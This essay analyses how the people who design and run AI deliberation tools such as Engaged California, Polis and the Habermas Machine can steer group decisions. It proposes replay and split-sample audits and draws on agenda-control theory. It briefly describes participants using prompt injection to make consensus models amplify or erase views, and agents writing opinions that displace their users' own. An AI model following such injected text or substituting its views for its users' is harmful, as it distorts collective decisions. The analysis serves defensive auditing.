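# Capture of AI Deliberation and Coordination Tools by the People Who Build and Run Them

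## How AI deliberation and coordination tools work, and who controls each part

An AI *deliberation tool* is a program that collects, summarises, ranks or mediates the views of a group trying to reach a decision. A state agency might use one to read several thousand comments on a rebuilding plan. A *coordination tool*, such as an AI mediator between two companies, helps parties find, agree or enforce a deal. Most recent tools run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, but some older ones need only statistics.

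Besides the participants, four parties shape such a tool. The *commissioner*, typically a ministry, a city or an agency, orders a deliberation and decides what happens to its result. The *designer* sets the tool's prompts (the written instructions that the model receives), objective, counting rule and interface. The *operator* runs the tool day to day and can change it. The *model supplier* is the company or project that provides the general AI model the tool uses. One organisation often holds several of these roles. *Designer capture* is the use of control over a tool's design or operation to turn a group's decisions toward the controller's ends instead of the group's. The opportunity exists wherever one of these parties makes a choice that the participants do not see, and there are many such choices.

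### One decision, stage by stage

| Stage | What someone has to settle | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The topic, its wording, the options allowed | Commissioner |
| Recruitment | Whom to invite, how, and whether to pay them | Commissioner, operator |
| Briefing | What participants read or hear first | Commissioner, designer, invited experts |
| Contributions | What to say, and which comments break the rules | Participants; the operator moderates |
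| Summary | How thousands of comments become a few themes or options | Designer and operator, through the supplier's model |
| Aggregation | The *aggregation rule*, which turns many votes or views into one result | Designer |
| Published result | What the report puts first, and which data go with it | Operator, commissioner |
| Official response | What to do about it | Commissioner |

Engaged California, a program of the state's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI), has a fairly full public record. It held its first deliberation in 2025, on recovery from the Palisades and Eaton fires that hit Los Angeles that January.

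The state chose the question. It had planned to start with social media rules for young people, but The Democracy Column reported that officials changed the subject after the fires, just weeks before the launch. The change was sensible, but participants had no part in it. They did have a say within the topic. The program listed ten disaster-related issues, and between March and 16 May 2025 participants rated how important it was to discuss each one further and added comments, as Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* describes.

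Participants in Engaged California chose to take part. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* reports that more than 3,000 affected residents were invited, and Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that the program worked with over 900 people, all unpaid. Volunteers can differ from the people who stay away, so some organisers prefer a *mini-public*, a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) thought the mix of people was reasonable given the time available, but asked for stratified sampling and some random selection in future. Weinberg helped design the program and belongs to Carnegie California, one of its partners, so the review's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. Weinberg also wanted the briefing to include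 plain-language papers and worked scenarios. Short written comments, which could be posted at any hour, suited people who had lost their homes, but Weinberg thought they were not detailed enough for hard trade-offs.

ODI then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find themes in the comments. Staff wrote the prompts, tried several wordings and concentrated on the answers that recurred across them. This is an easy and decent check on the prompt, but it cannot catch a slant in the model itself, because every wording went through the same model. ODI also posted the comments for download on Engaged California's page *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery*, so an outsider can repeat the analysis with a different model.

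The sharpest narrowing came after that, when leaders from policy, disaster relief and the community, working with generative AI, reduced 1,289 comments to 19 policy options, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. One resident had proposed buying out homeowners and letting the burned land return to wilderness, and whether an idea like that reaches a ballot depends on the people who write the options.

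Residents then voted on the 19 options. The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI)'s *Fire survivors shaping LA fire rebuilding action plan* explains that the platform built the action plan from the five options with "the highest consensus across the entire community". These were buried power lines, better water supply for firefighting, communications that survive a network failure, a catalogue of financial help, and teams to guide people through permits. ODI counted 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option. Whoever designed the vote decided how to measure consensus and how many options would win.

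ODI's account of the official response lists work on all five. It also lists debris removal, which crews were already doing in March, months before the vote, so the list doesn't reliably show what the deliberation changed. In a column that ArcaMax carried in 2026, Weinberg and the program's founder credit the plan with visibly shaping decisions, including the decision to bury power lines. The plan may have done so, but showing it would require comparing those decisions with what the agencies had planned anyway.

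A second engagement, with state employees in late 2025, shows more clearly what an operator can change along the way. Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments on making government more efficient. *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, by the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI), recounts that ODI set out to rank the most popular solutions by having a model extract each proposed solution and counting repeats. The comments were too long and tangled to match up, so staff dropped the ranking and sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers built the first categories by hand from a random sample, a model applied them to the rest, and engineers compared its labels with the researchers'. Sometimes, when the model could not place a comment, it attached all 65 subthemes to it. Staff rewrote the prompt and labelled the last awkward cases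 themselves. Dropping the ranking looks like the honest choice for that data, but it meant that the operator chose what kind of result to produce after reading the answers.

ODI's director serves at the governor's pleasure, so the commissioner and the operator are in one chain of command. A new law, which CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) reproduces, loosens this slightly from January 2027. It will let either the Speaker of the Assembly or the President pro Tempore of the Senate choose a topic, as well as the Secretary of Government Operations, who is a member of the governor's administration. An earlier version, in an analysis by the California State Assembly, had left topics to the program itself. Outside organisations may help fund the program but may not choose topics or take part in the deliberation. ODI must report which platform it used and why. It will also continue to design, operate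 and maintain that platform, so the law widens who can choose the question but leaves the later stages with ODI.

### Polis: voting on short statements

Polis is an open-source tool that predates the current language models. An organiser opens a conversation with a question and a few "seed" statements. Each participant sees one short statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another, which removes most opportunities for arguments.

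The software records votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into a few groups. Then it reports the statements that set one group apart from the rest and those that win support in every group. Suppose a town discusses a bus lane. One group likes the lane, another hates it, and both want the buses to run later at night. A simple count of votes in favour might put the lane first if enough of its supporters took part. A *bridging rule*, an aggregation rule that favours statements supported by people who usually disagree, would put the later buses first.

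In Polis, participants write most of the statements, and the software groups participants by how they vote, without being told in advance who belongs together. The organiser writes the seed statements, which early voters see first, and moderators can reject a statement before anyone votes on it. The designer decides how the software groups participants. The designer also decides how it chooses which statements to show each person, an important power once there are more statements than anyone will read. Language models now often summarise the votes in prose at the end, which gives a Polis conversation the same summary stage as any other deliberation.

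### The Habermas Machine: drafting a common statement

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Habermas Machine as a research system. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
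2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those predicted rankings to choose what to put forward.
4. The members rate and rank the statements they receive, and a count of their real rankings picks a winner.
5. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winner.
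6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the members rank again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. For the headline result, they compared it with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison had no round of criticism. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether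 the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

The criticism stage seems to work. In three further sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revised statement only because it came last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised drafts came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Members ranked the drafts that drew on the criticisms higher.

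These results are dated as a measure of ability, since the system ran on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model several generations old. Its effect on participants' own opinions matters more for capture. Groups were less divided after mediation, while groups that only exchanged views directly showed no such change. Tessler and colleagues looked for a bias in the AI that might explain the shifts and did not find one. But if a drafting system can bring people's opinions closer together, it matters a good deal who decides which position they move toward.

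DeepMind designed the tool, ran it and supplied its models. Its researchers vetted about 5,500 questions that a language model had drafted. They also set the objective, which was to maximize the group's approval, and trained the two models for it on earlier participants' ratings. Group members knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but they could not see the drafts that lost the simulated election. A designer with other aims could change the objective or the training data without changing the interface.

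### Coordination tools: mediators, negotiators and arbitrators

Tools for making and enforcing deals are less developed. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published design sketches for several. The most modest is a facilitator for groups of 3 to 300 people. It interviews each person briefly, at a time that suits them, then presents the positions back to the group and suggests next steps. People approve or complain, and the system tries again, for longer if the decision is important. The design is close to the Habermas Machine, with the next steps added.

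In the sketch for automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate. The delegates talk through a neutral third-party mediation system and come back to the people they represent with a proposal, or with a decision that only those people can make. Much of the expected benefit comes from letting each side tell the mediator things it would never tell the other side. This also gives the mediator much of its power, because neither side can check what the mediator does with the other's secrets.

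Arbitration goes further because the tool decides the outcome. Parties put a standard clause in their contract that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator takes evidence from each side over private channels, investigates disputed facts and, where it can, carries out the remedy itself, for instance by releasing money held in escrow. Parties can appeal to a human, though the sketch predicts that few will need to, and sample audits check quality.

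The designs assume that the third party is neutral but do not ensure it. In a contract between a large platform and a small seller, the platform normally writes the arbitration clause and therefore picks the arbitrator. If most mediators ran on one supplier's model, they would all share any weakness in how it handles a particular type of conflict. Even a well-intentioned designer faces a limit that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation of an item private, and either could turn out to value it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A mediator will therefore miss some good deals or leave the parties a reason to misstate their valuations, and its designer influences which deals fail and who is worse off as a result.

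### Official use in 2025 and 2026, and what supporters expect

Governments already use deliberation tools, mostly to read more comments than their staff could. California's third engagement, on AI and work, was the first open to the whole state. Its public questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026 (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The governor's office promised a second phase of live discussions among a smaller group that would reflect the state's workforce (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). More than 2,700 people took part, in a state of about 39 million, according to Engaged California's results page, *What we heard*.

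Government Technology reported that the questionnaire asked how AI had affected people's jobs, what it would do to the economy and what government should do about it. But *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support, and none is mainly about jobs: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The change in subject may have come from the participants, the live discussions, or the people and models that sorted the answers. An auditor would need the raw comments to find out.

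In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents in and around Bowling Green about the area's next 25 years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the results with Google's models. The Scottish Government tried Consult, a tool from the British government's in-house AI team, on replies to a 2025 consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) also describes Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI helped the city work through more than 4,000 long answers about a land-use dispute, and Taiwan's vTaiwan process, which has used Polis to inform government action.

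Supporters mainly expect these tools to let far more people deliberate together. A citizens' assembly usually seats 50 to 200 people and needs facilitators, rooms and pay. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that language models can add participants at little extra cost. A model can prompt people to reflect before they post, group and summarise what they write, and help keep the discussion civil. Weinberg also hopes for translation, plain-language help with technical documents, and records that let citizens trace what became of their input.

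The cases above are hard to reconcile with another claim by Enríquez and colleagues, that none of this requires AI to make judgments or draw conclusions on anyone's behalf. Somebody, with a model's help, judged that 1,289 comments could be reduced to 19 options. The Habermas Machine discards drafts based on predictions of what people would think of them. Enríquez and colleagues themselves warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views, and leaving a view out of a summary involves a judgment about it.

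Weinberg worries more about the public bodies that buy the technology than about the technology itself. These bodies rarely have staff who can evaluate such a tool, and they routinely waive or neglect their right to audit it. A small number of AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of what the tools run on. A public body in that position still chooses the question and signs the contract, but the vendor decides how to summarise and count the answers.

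## What counts as capture, and how to test for it

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for cases where an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. An airline that profits from a safety rule has not necessarily captured the safety agency, because it may have been lucky or the rule may be good for everybody. Anyone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest was, in a form that evidence could prove wrong. They then have to show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move.

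Bagg (2021), in *Fighting Power with Power*, builds on this work but widens the concept of capture to include any public power that serves a faction or private actor at the public's expense. He writes that the people who benefit often start and maintain capture on purpose, but his concept does not require them to.

Capture usually involves three parties: the public, the officials who decide, and a faction that influences the officials through donations, job offers, threats or years of friendly contact. That influence often leaves traces. With a deliberation tool, the faction and the official can be the same party. Suppose a property company supplies the consultation platform for a district where it wants to build. It doesn't need to bribe anyone, only to write a prompt, so an auditor who looks for payments and meetings will find none. Any evidence will be in the design records of which versions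 the company tried, what it knew about their results, and when it settled on one.

An interested party can have this kind of power without building the tool. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell on Programmable Mutter, discusses a 2023 call in which OpenAI sought teams to try out democratic processes for deciding how AI systems should behave. The suggested questions included how to present disputed views, but not who decides on releasing new models or who gets the money. The results would bind OpenAI only if it later chose to let them. OpenAI both commissioned the work and had a large stake in the answers, so capture was possible, but this doesn't show that it happened. Farrell thinks many of the people involved in such projects are sincere, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard a convenient result is not proof of capture.

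Designer capture has three elements. First, a party controls a choice in the design or operation of a tool. Second, the choice moves the group's decision toward that party's goals and away from the group's. Third, the party makes the choice, or knowingly keeps it, because of that effect. The third element keeps Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent but extends it to people who find a slant and leave it in place.

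Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when it isn't. The ministry may still learn things from a consultation biased in its favor that it would never learn otherwise, so it usually makes sense to try repairing a captured tool before scrapping it.

### Problems that resemble capture

Unintended bias can produce the same output as deliberate manipulation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when researchers use language models to label texts, much as a deliberation tool sorts comments into themes. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and a handful of reasonable prompts, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, with nobody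 trying to cheat. Someone who wanted to cheat could produce a false effect in 94% of the cases where none existed, and reverse a real one in 68%, just by choosing among the same models and prompts. Newer models probably make fewer accidental errors, but an honest analysis and a rigged one will still look almost identical afterwards, so an auditor can seldom tell them apart from the output.

Participants can also game a tool. *Reasoning Enhances Robustness to Prompt Injection in LLM-Based Consensus* (2026) examines contributions that people write to make the model amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. Here the participants are steering the output, not the designer, though the designer may have been careless. Better filtering helps, but it also gives the operator a new reason to discard comments.

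Pressure from outsiders is the older, three-party kind of capture. For instance, a government might pressure a model supplier, whose model then treats some opinions differently in every tool that uses it. Farrell mentions the Trump administration's executive order against "woke AI" as an attempt to gain this kind of control over language models. The remedy for outside pressure conflicts with the remedy for capture by designers, because the independence that protects an honest designer from political pressure also makes a self-interested designer harder to stop.

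Finally, a model may bias the result without anyone instructing it to. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had substantial notes on the person they represented, so the model's habits had probably displaced some of the users' views. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a related drift among people. When agents made up a large share of a group, it converged strongly, but on more abstract expressions with less basis in human experience. From outside, such a consensus may look like any other. A designer who used the model because of this drift would be capturing the group. Otherwise the fault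 is in the model, and replacing the designer would not fix it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a county planner running a consultation is certain, on good evidence, that nobody should rebuild on a hillside that keeps burning. She adjusts the prompt until the AI summary puts residents' fear of fire first and their wish to go home near the end. She gains nothing by doing this. If she is right about the hillside, the public may benefit, and Carpenter and Moss would then have no reason to call it capture.

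It is still designer capture, because the test is whether the decision followed the group's ends, and the planner replaced the residents' judgment with her own without telling them. The honest alternative was to put the case against rebuilding in the briefing, under the county's name, where residents could read it and reject it. A designer who would be embarrassed to explain a choice to the participants before they vote should probably not make it. Sincere certainty can also come from a biased source. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, points to research on officials who depend on an industry for information and end up favouring it by default, without any bad intent.

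A value that the designer holds openly is different from capture. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. This is a serious criticism of the design, but DeepMind published the objective, and nothing suggests that it chose agreement to push a particular policy.

In the other hard case, the slant begins as an accident. A city's summarising model handles comments in Spanish badly and drops many of them. After the first report, an engineer notices the problem and sees that most of the lost comments were complaints about the city's own permit office. Her manager decides to leave the model alone. That decision makes the slant capture, because someone who could have fixed it kept it for its effect. A dated bug report would be good evidence that the operator knew, so an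 outsider who finds a slant should tell the operator in writing. The operator may have a decent reason to wait, such as a fix that would break something else, but now has to give that reason.

As a side effect, this rule rewards operators who never test for capture. A commissioner can deal with that by writing regular tests into the contract.

### How the steering tool can become the steerer

A group adopts a deliberation tool to help it steer. The argument that the tool's controller may end up steering the group has four premises:

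1. Several designs are defensible.
2. They give different results from the same views.
3. One party chooses among them.
4. The others cannot see the choice or cannot undo it.

If all four hold, whoever chooses the design can choose any result that a defensible design could produce, while the participants believe that they chose it themselves.

Voting theory supports the first two premises. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters. Suppose they are ranking three uses for an empty site. Four people put a park first, housing second and a fire station last. Two prefer housing, then the fire station, then the park. One prefers the fire station, then housing, then the park. If the option with the most first choices wins, the park wins with four. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, housing wins with 9 points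 to the park's 8. A designer can defend either result, the park as the majority's favourite or housing as the only option that nobody ranked last.

Language models add many more choices of this kind. Low and colleagues took the stored opinions from ten deliberations and compared ten methods of producing one group statement. In the simplest method, a single model read all the opinions and wrote the statement. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for something specific, AI judges rated the statements much easier to act on. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge's average score rose from 1.8 to 3.9 and another's from 1.4 to 2.9. A ministry that wanted to avoid commitments could choose the vaguer prompt and justify it as more inclusive.

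The two judges disagreed about which statement represented people better. One preferred the specific version in 26% of its clear verdicts and the other in 87%, so the choice of judge can decide the outcome of an audit.

The third premise describes most current tools. California's data office, for example, writes its own prompts and runs its own platform. Whether the fourth holds varies far more from tool to tool. Outsiders can re-sort California's published wildfire comments, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group never saw the losing drafts. The important property is *contestability*, the practical ability of affected people to challenge an output and have it corrected or withdrawn. A formal right may not provide it. Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the item most likely to misrepresent them, but only 8 of 91 users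 had ever revised an opinion. Some were surely content with their agents' work, but with so few people checking, many errors could survive.

The argument shows that designers have an opportunity for capture, but its size depends on the case. If every defensible design picks the same winner, the designer has no power over that result, however secretive the designer is. In other cases, a single design choice can be enough to change the result. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott steered a flying club's choice of aircraft by setting the order of its votes.

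### If every procedure shapes the result

One objection is that no procedure is neutral. Revel and Pénigaud hold that a group has no collective will apart from some way of finding it out. The same people can reach different results by secret ballot, which protects them from coercion, and by public ballot, which makes them answer for their votes. If influencing the result counts as capture, everyone who has chaired a meeting has done it.

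This is true of influence, which is why the definition of capture requires more than influence. Carpenter and Moss quote a similar warning from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A town that adopts the secret ballot years before a dispute, tells everybody, and can change the rule by a vote has shaped its later decisions without capturing them. Capture requires a controller who picks or keeps the rule because of how it will affect the decision. Secrecy and irreversibility let the controller act on that motive safely, but they do not prove it.

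The objection does limit what a test can establish, because without a neutral procedure there is no true result to compare with the published one. An auditor can still show that the same views would have supported other results too, and that the party in charge picked the one it liked.

### Farrell and Han: does neutral deliberation hide power?

Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han make a more radical complaint. They argue that much of the discussion of AI and democracy rests on an imagined democracy without politics, in which a balanced sample of people politely exchange reasons and a good process finds what they have in common. In real democracies, organised groups struggle over power and resources. Calling a tool neutral hides this struggle, since somebody still picks the topic and decides whether to act on the answer. Programmable Mutter adds that a sample resembling the public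 can provide information about the public, but the public has not authorised the sample to act and cannot hold it to account. The sample has often disbanded before anyone can object to its conclusions, and the sponsor can ignore any it finds inconvenient.

Organisation matters for capture because tools that consult people one at a time tend to make the fourth premise true. Nine hundred strangers who each typed a comment at home don't have the staff, lawyers or past experience that a union can draw on after losing a vote, and they may not even know who else lost.

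Deliberation theorists have a reasonable reply. Revel and Pénigaud already accept that there is no neutral reading of what a group wants. They would use AI summaries to help a public understand itself and leave binding decisions to accountable institutions, so parties and movements would keep competing as before. They also point out that confident, well-connected people can dominate a face-to-face meeting, while private written contributions give others a more equal say. A theorist can add that the ideal of free and informed discussion is the standard we use when we call a consultation rigged.

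The reply answers the charge that deliberation is pointless, but only part of the charge about power. An advisory result can still do harm if a minister presents it as the public's wish. Revel and Pénigaud also go too far in suggesting that such tools would have no gatekeepers apart from the models, because whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions is a gatekeeper too.

In his work on citizens chosen by lot, Bagg argues that agenda setters and facilitators have great discretion over open-ended tasks such as writing legislation, much more than they have over narrow judgments on particular cases. By the same reasoning, a tool that condenses thousands of free-text comments into a plan needs closer testing than one that counts votes on a fixed proposal.

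### A working test

The premises translate into five steps for an auditor:

1. **List the design choices.** Record every choice between the question and the published result, with its date and the person who made it.
2. **List defensible alternatives.** People with opposing interests should agree on this list before anyone sees what the alternatives produce. Otherwise the auditor can rig the test just as the designer could rig the tool.
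3. **Compare the results.** Change one choice at a time, then try some combinations.
4. **Ask who chose and who gained.** Include gains in reputation and freedom from unwelcome commitments as well as money.
5. **Ask whether the losers could notice and reverse the choice.** Find out how many have tried, and what happened.

For the third step, let *D* be the set of defensible designs and *r(d)* the result of design *d*. The measure is the share of designs in *D* for which *r(d)* matches the published result. Baumann and colleagues use a similar measure, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable setup gives a wrong conclusion, but they could check conclusions against human labels, and a deliberation has no known correct result. If 19 of 20 designs agree with the published result, the choice of design hardly mattered. If only 3 do, someone should explain why the tool used one of those 3. Close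 results deserve the most attention, because in Baumann and colleagues' data the error rate approached 70% for findings near the usual threshold of statistical significance.

A low share is still not proof of capture, because it may reflect an accident or an honest preference for an unusual method. To distinguish these from capture, the auditor needs the design records and can also compare repeated consultations. Suppose that in each of ten separate consultations, half the defensible designs would have favoured the operator's preferred option. One favourable choice would not be suspicious, but if the operator had chosen designs without regard to the outcome, ten in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times.

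### Replay tests and split-sample tests

How to carry out the comparison depends on whether the design choice comes before or after people speak.

Summaries and counting rules take effect after people have contributed, so an auditor can check them with a *replay test*, running the recorded contributions through a changed design to see whether the result changes. The test is inexpensive and asks nothing more of participants, and an outsider can do it years later if the operator has kept the data and software. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should first run the unchanged design several times to measure how much the result varies on its own.

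In the Habermolt comparison, Low and colleagues found that win rates changed considerably when different models had written the statements being compared, so they used the platform's own model to write all the new ones. They also showed each pair of statements to the judges in both orders and counted only the verdicts that stayed the same.

A replay becomes unreliable once people respond to something the tool has produced. Members of a Habermas Machine group would have written different criticisms if they had seen a different first draft, and no recording contains those criticisms. An auditor can replay that system up to the first draft that members see, but needs human participants to test anything after that.

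The same difficulty affects the *agenda* (the question, the options allowed and the order of decisions) and the *framing* (the wording, information and emphasis that come with the question). Both change what people say. Answers to "How should we speed up rebuilding?" will contain little about whether to rebuild at all, and later analysis can't recover the missing opinions. These choices should be tested with a *split-sample test*, in which the organiser randomly divides participants into groups, gives each group a different version of the question, briefing or facilitator, and compares their conclusions. Everything else should stay the same, including the model that writes the summary.

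Random division is essential. Habermolt's agents produced more varied opinions after interviewing their users about the topic than when they worked from memory. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users chose whether to ask for one, so the difference might reflect the kind of person who asks.

Split samples cost more than replays and need more people. If 900 participants are split into two halves and answer separately, the gap in support for a proposal has to reach about 6.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. When people deliberate together they influence one another, so the organiser has to compare whole groups, and ten tables of 50 provide much less evidence than 500 separate answers. Having AI agents play the participants would be cheaper, but agents that start two-thirds of their opinions with the same phrase are a poor guide to how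 people would react. The commissioner has to plan the test before sending any invitations, because it can't be run once every participant has seen the official question. Since the commissioner usually wrote that question, someone else should choose the rival version.

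## Checking who chooses the question, the options and their order

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that planned to settle the size and make-up of its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they recall that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that members disagreed strongly about those. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda, so they wrote one that steered the club toward the fleet they wanted.

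Nobody can compare a few hundred fleets in one meeting. An agenda can break the choice into smaller questions, such as how many planes to have, and each answer rules out many fleets.

Levine and Plott claimed only that control of the agenda could by itself decide a result "within a range of circumstances". They did not know where that range ended or exactly what principles the influence rested on. They wrote both the agenda and the account of it, and the club never held a second meeting with a different agenda for comparison.

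A made-up case shows how such an agenda can work. Suppose 20 members are choosing between three fleets:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Four-seaters only | Add a six-seater | Add a trainer |
| 7 | Add a six-seater | Four-seaters only | Add a trainer |
| 5 | Add a trainer | Add a six-seater | Four-seaters only |

The fleet with a six-seater would beat the plain fleet by 12 to 8 and the fleet with a trainer by 15 to 5. But the outcome depends on which of two natural-sounding questions the chair asks first. If the chair starts with "Should we have a six-seater?" and all the members vote for the side that includes their favourite, they reject it by 13 to 7. The plain fleet then beats the fleet with a trainer by 15 to 5. If the chair asks about the trainer first, the members reject it and then choose the six-seater.

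The five people who want a trainer could prevent the first result by voting for the six-seater, their second choice, but only if they foresaw it. The same thing can happen in a deliberation tool that asks people to pick a theme and then a proposal within the winning theme. Whoever decides what each theme covers can eliminate a popular compromise before anyone compares it with its rivals.

### When every option loses to another

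In the flying example one option beats each of the others head to head, so an auditor who had everyone's full ranking could show that the agenda kept the majority's choice from winning. Sometimes there is no such option to find. Suppose 100 people rank three plans:

- 35 rank them A, B, C.
- 33 rank them B, C, A.
- 32 rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. This is a voting cycle, in which each person's ranking is consistent but the majority's preferences are circular.

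Now let the group compare two plans and put the winner against the third. If people simply vote for the plan they prefer each time, the plan that enters last always wins:

| First vote | The winner then meets | Result if people vote for what they prefer | Result if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

The last column assumes that people know the order and think ahead. In the top row, they can see that A would lose to C in the next vote, while B would beat C. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between C and B, and 68 people prefer B. Looking ahead changes the winner in every row, but each plan still wins under one of the three orders. A chair who knows how people vote can therefore still get any plan chosen by picking a different order.

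McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a result far more general than the three-option case. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, restate it in words. Suppose that policies differ in at least two respects, such as how much to spend and where to spend it, so that each policy is a point on a map. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever policy is nearer to it. There is almost never a point that no other point can beat, and without one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other.

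A chair could therefore reach any policy, however extreme. To do this, the chair must know everyone's preferences and control the order of the votes, their number, and how far each proposal departs from the last. Voters must also vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, even if they barely prefer it, without looking ahead or making deals. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) later showed that the cycles also arise under much more general preferences. Under those preferences, the chair can even reach policies that everybody likes less than some available alternative.

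Feld and colleagues think that people have exaggerated this, and their case is persuasive for large groups. They use what they call the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line across the map with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. If the yolk's radius is *r*, one majority vote can move the policy at most 2*r* further from its centre. With a radius of 5, a chair who wanted to move the policy from the centre to a point 60 units away would need at least six votes, and the proposals would have to swing back and forth across the map in ever larger jumps, which participants would probably notice. Moving toward the centre never takes more than two votes.

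They expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, but they have not measured this. If they are right, a chair would find it much harder to pull a large consultation toward an extreme than to do the same to a committee of a dozen. They also list ordinary rules that limit the chair further: capping the number of proposals, announcing the whole agenda before the first vote, limiting how much each proposal can change, and voting on the status quo last. The last rule is easy to adopt and guarantees that no proposal passes unless a majority prefers it to the status quo.

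### A chair who can revise the agenda

Announcing the agenda in advance helps because it lets voters look ahead, but it helps much less if the chair can then change the agenda in response to each vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a chair who makes a new proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. The voters reason perfectly about what will follow, and the chair cannot make binding promises. Even so, in a wide range of cases, the chair always gets her favourite policy.

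An earlier version, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, takes an example through to its end. There are four policies, and the chair likes *w* best, then *x*, then *y*, then *z*. The policy in force is *z*. Three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: *z, w, x, y*
- Voter 2: *x, y, z, w*
- Voter 3: *y, z, w, x*

All three voters prefer *z*, which they already have, to *w*, which the chair wants. The chair proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each proposal passes.

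The reason is easiest to see by working backward from the last round. In that round the group has *x*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to it. In the first round, the voters know that accepting *y* leads to *w*, and that if they reject *y*, the chair will use the two remaining rounds to take them to *y* and then *x*. So they are choosing between *w* and *x*, and again voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*. All three would be better off if they could make a binding agreement to reject everything, but without one, two of them will always have a reason to vote for a proposal.

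The general result requires that, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another policy that both the chair and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call this condition manipulability. In the standard model, it almost always holds when a decision covers three or more separate issues. It also holds whenever proposals can include side payments, and then three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. A chair can therefore gain by bundling a simple question with other issues, even settled ones.

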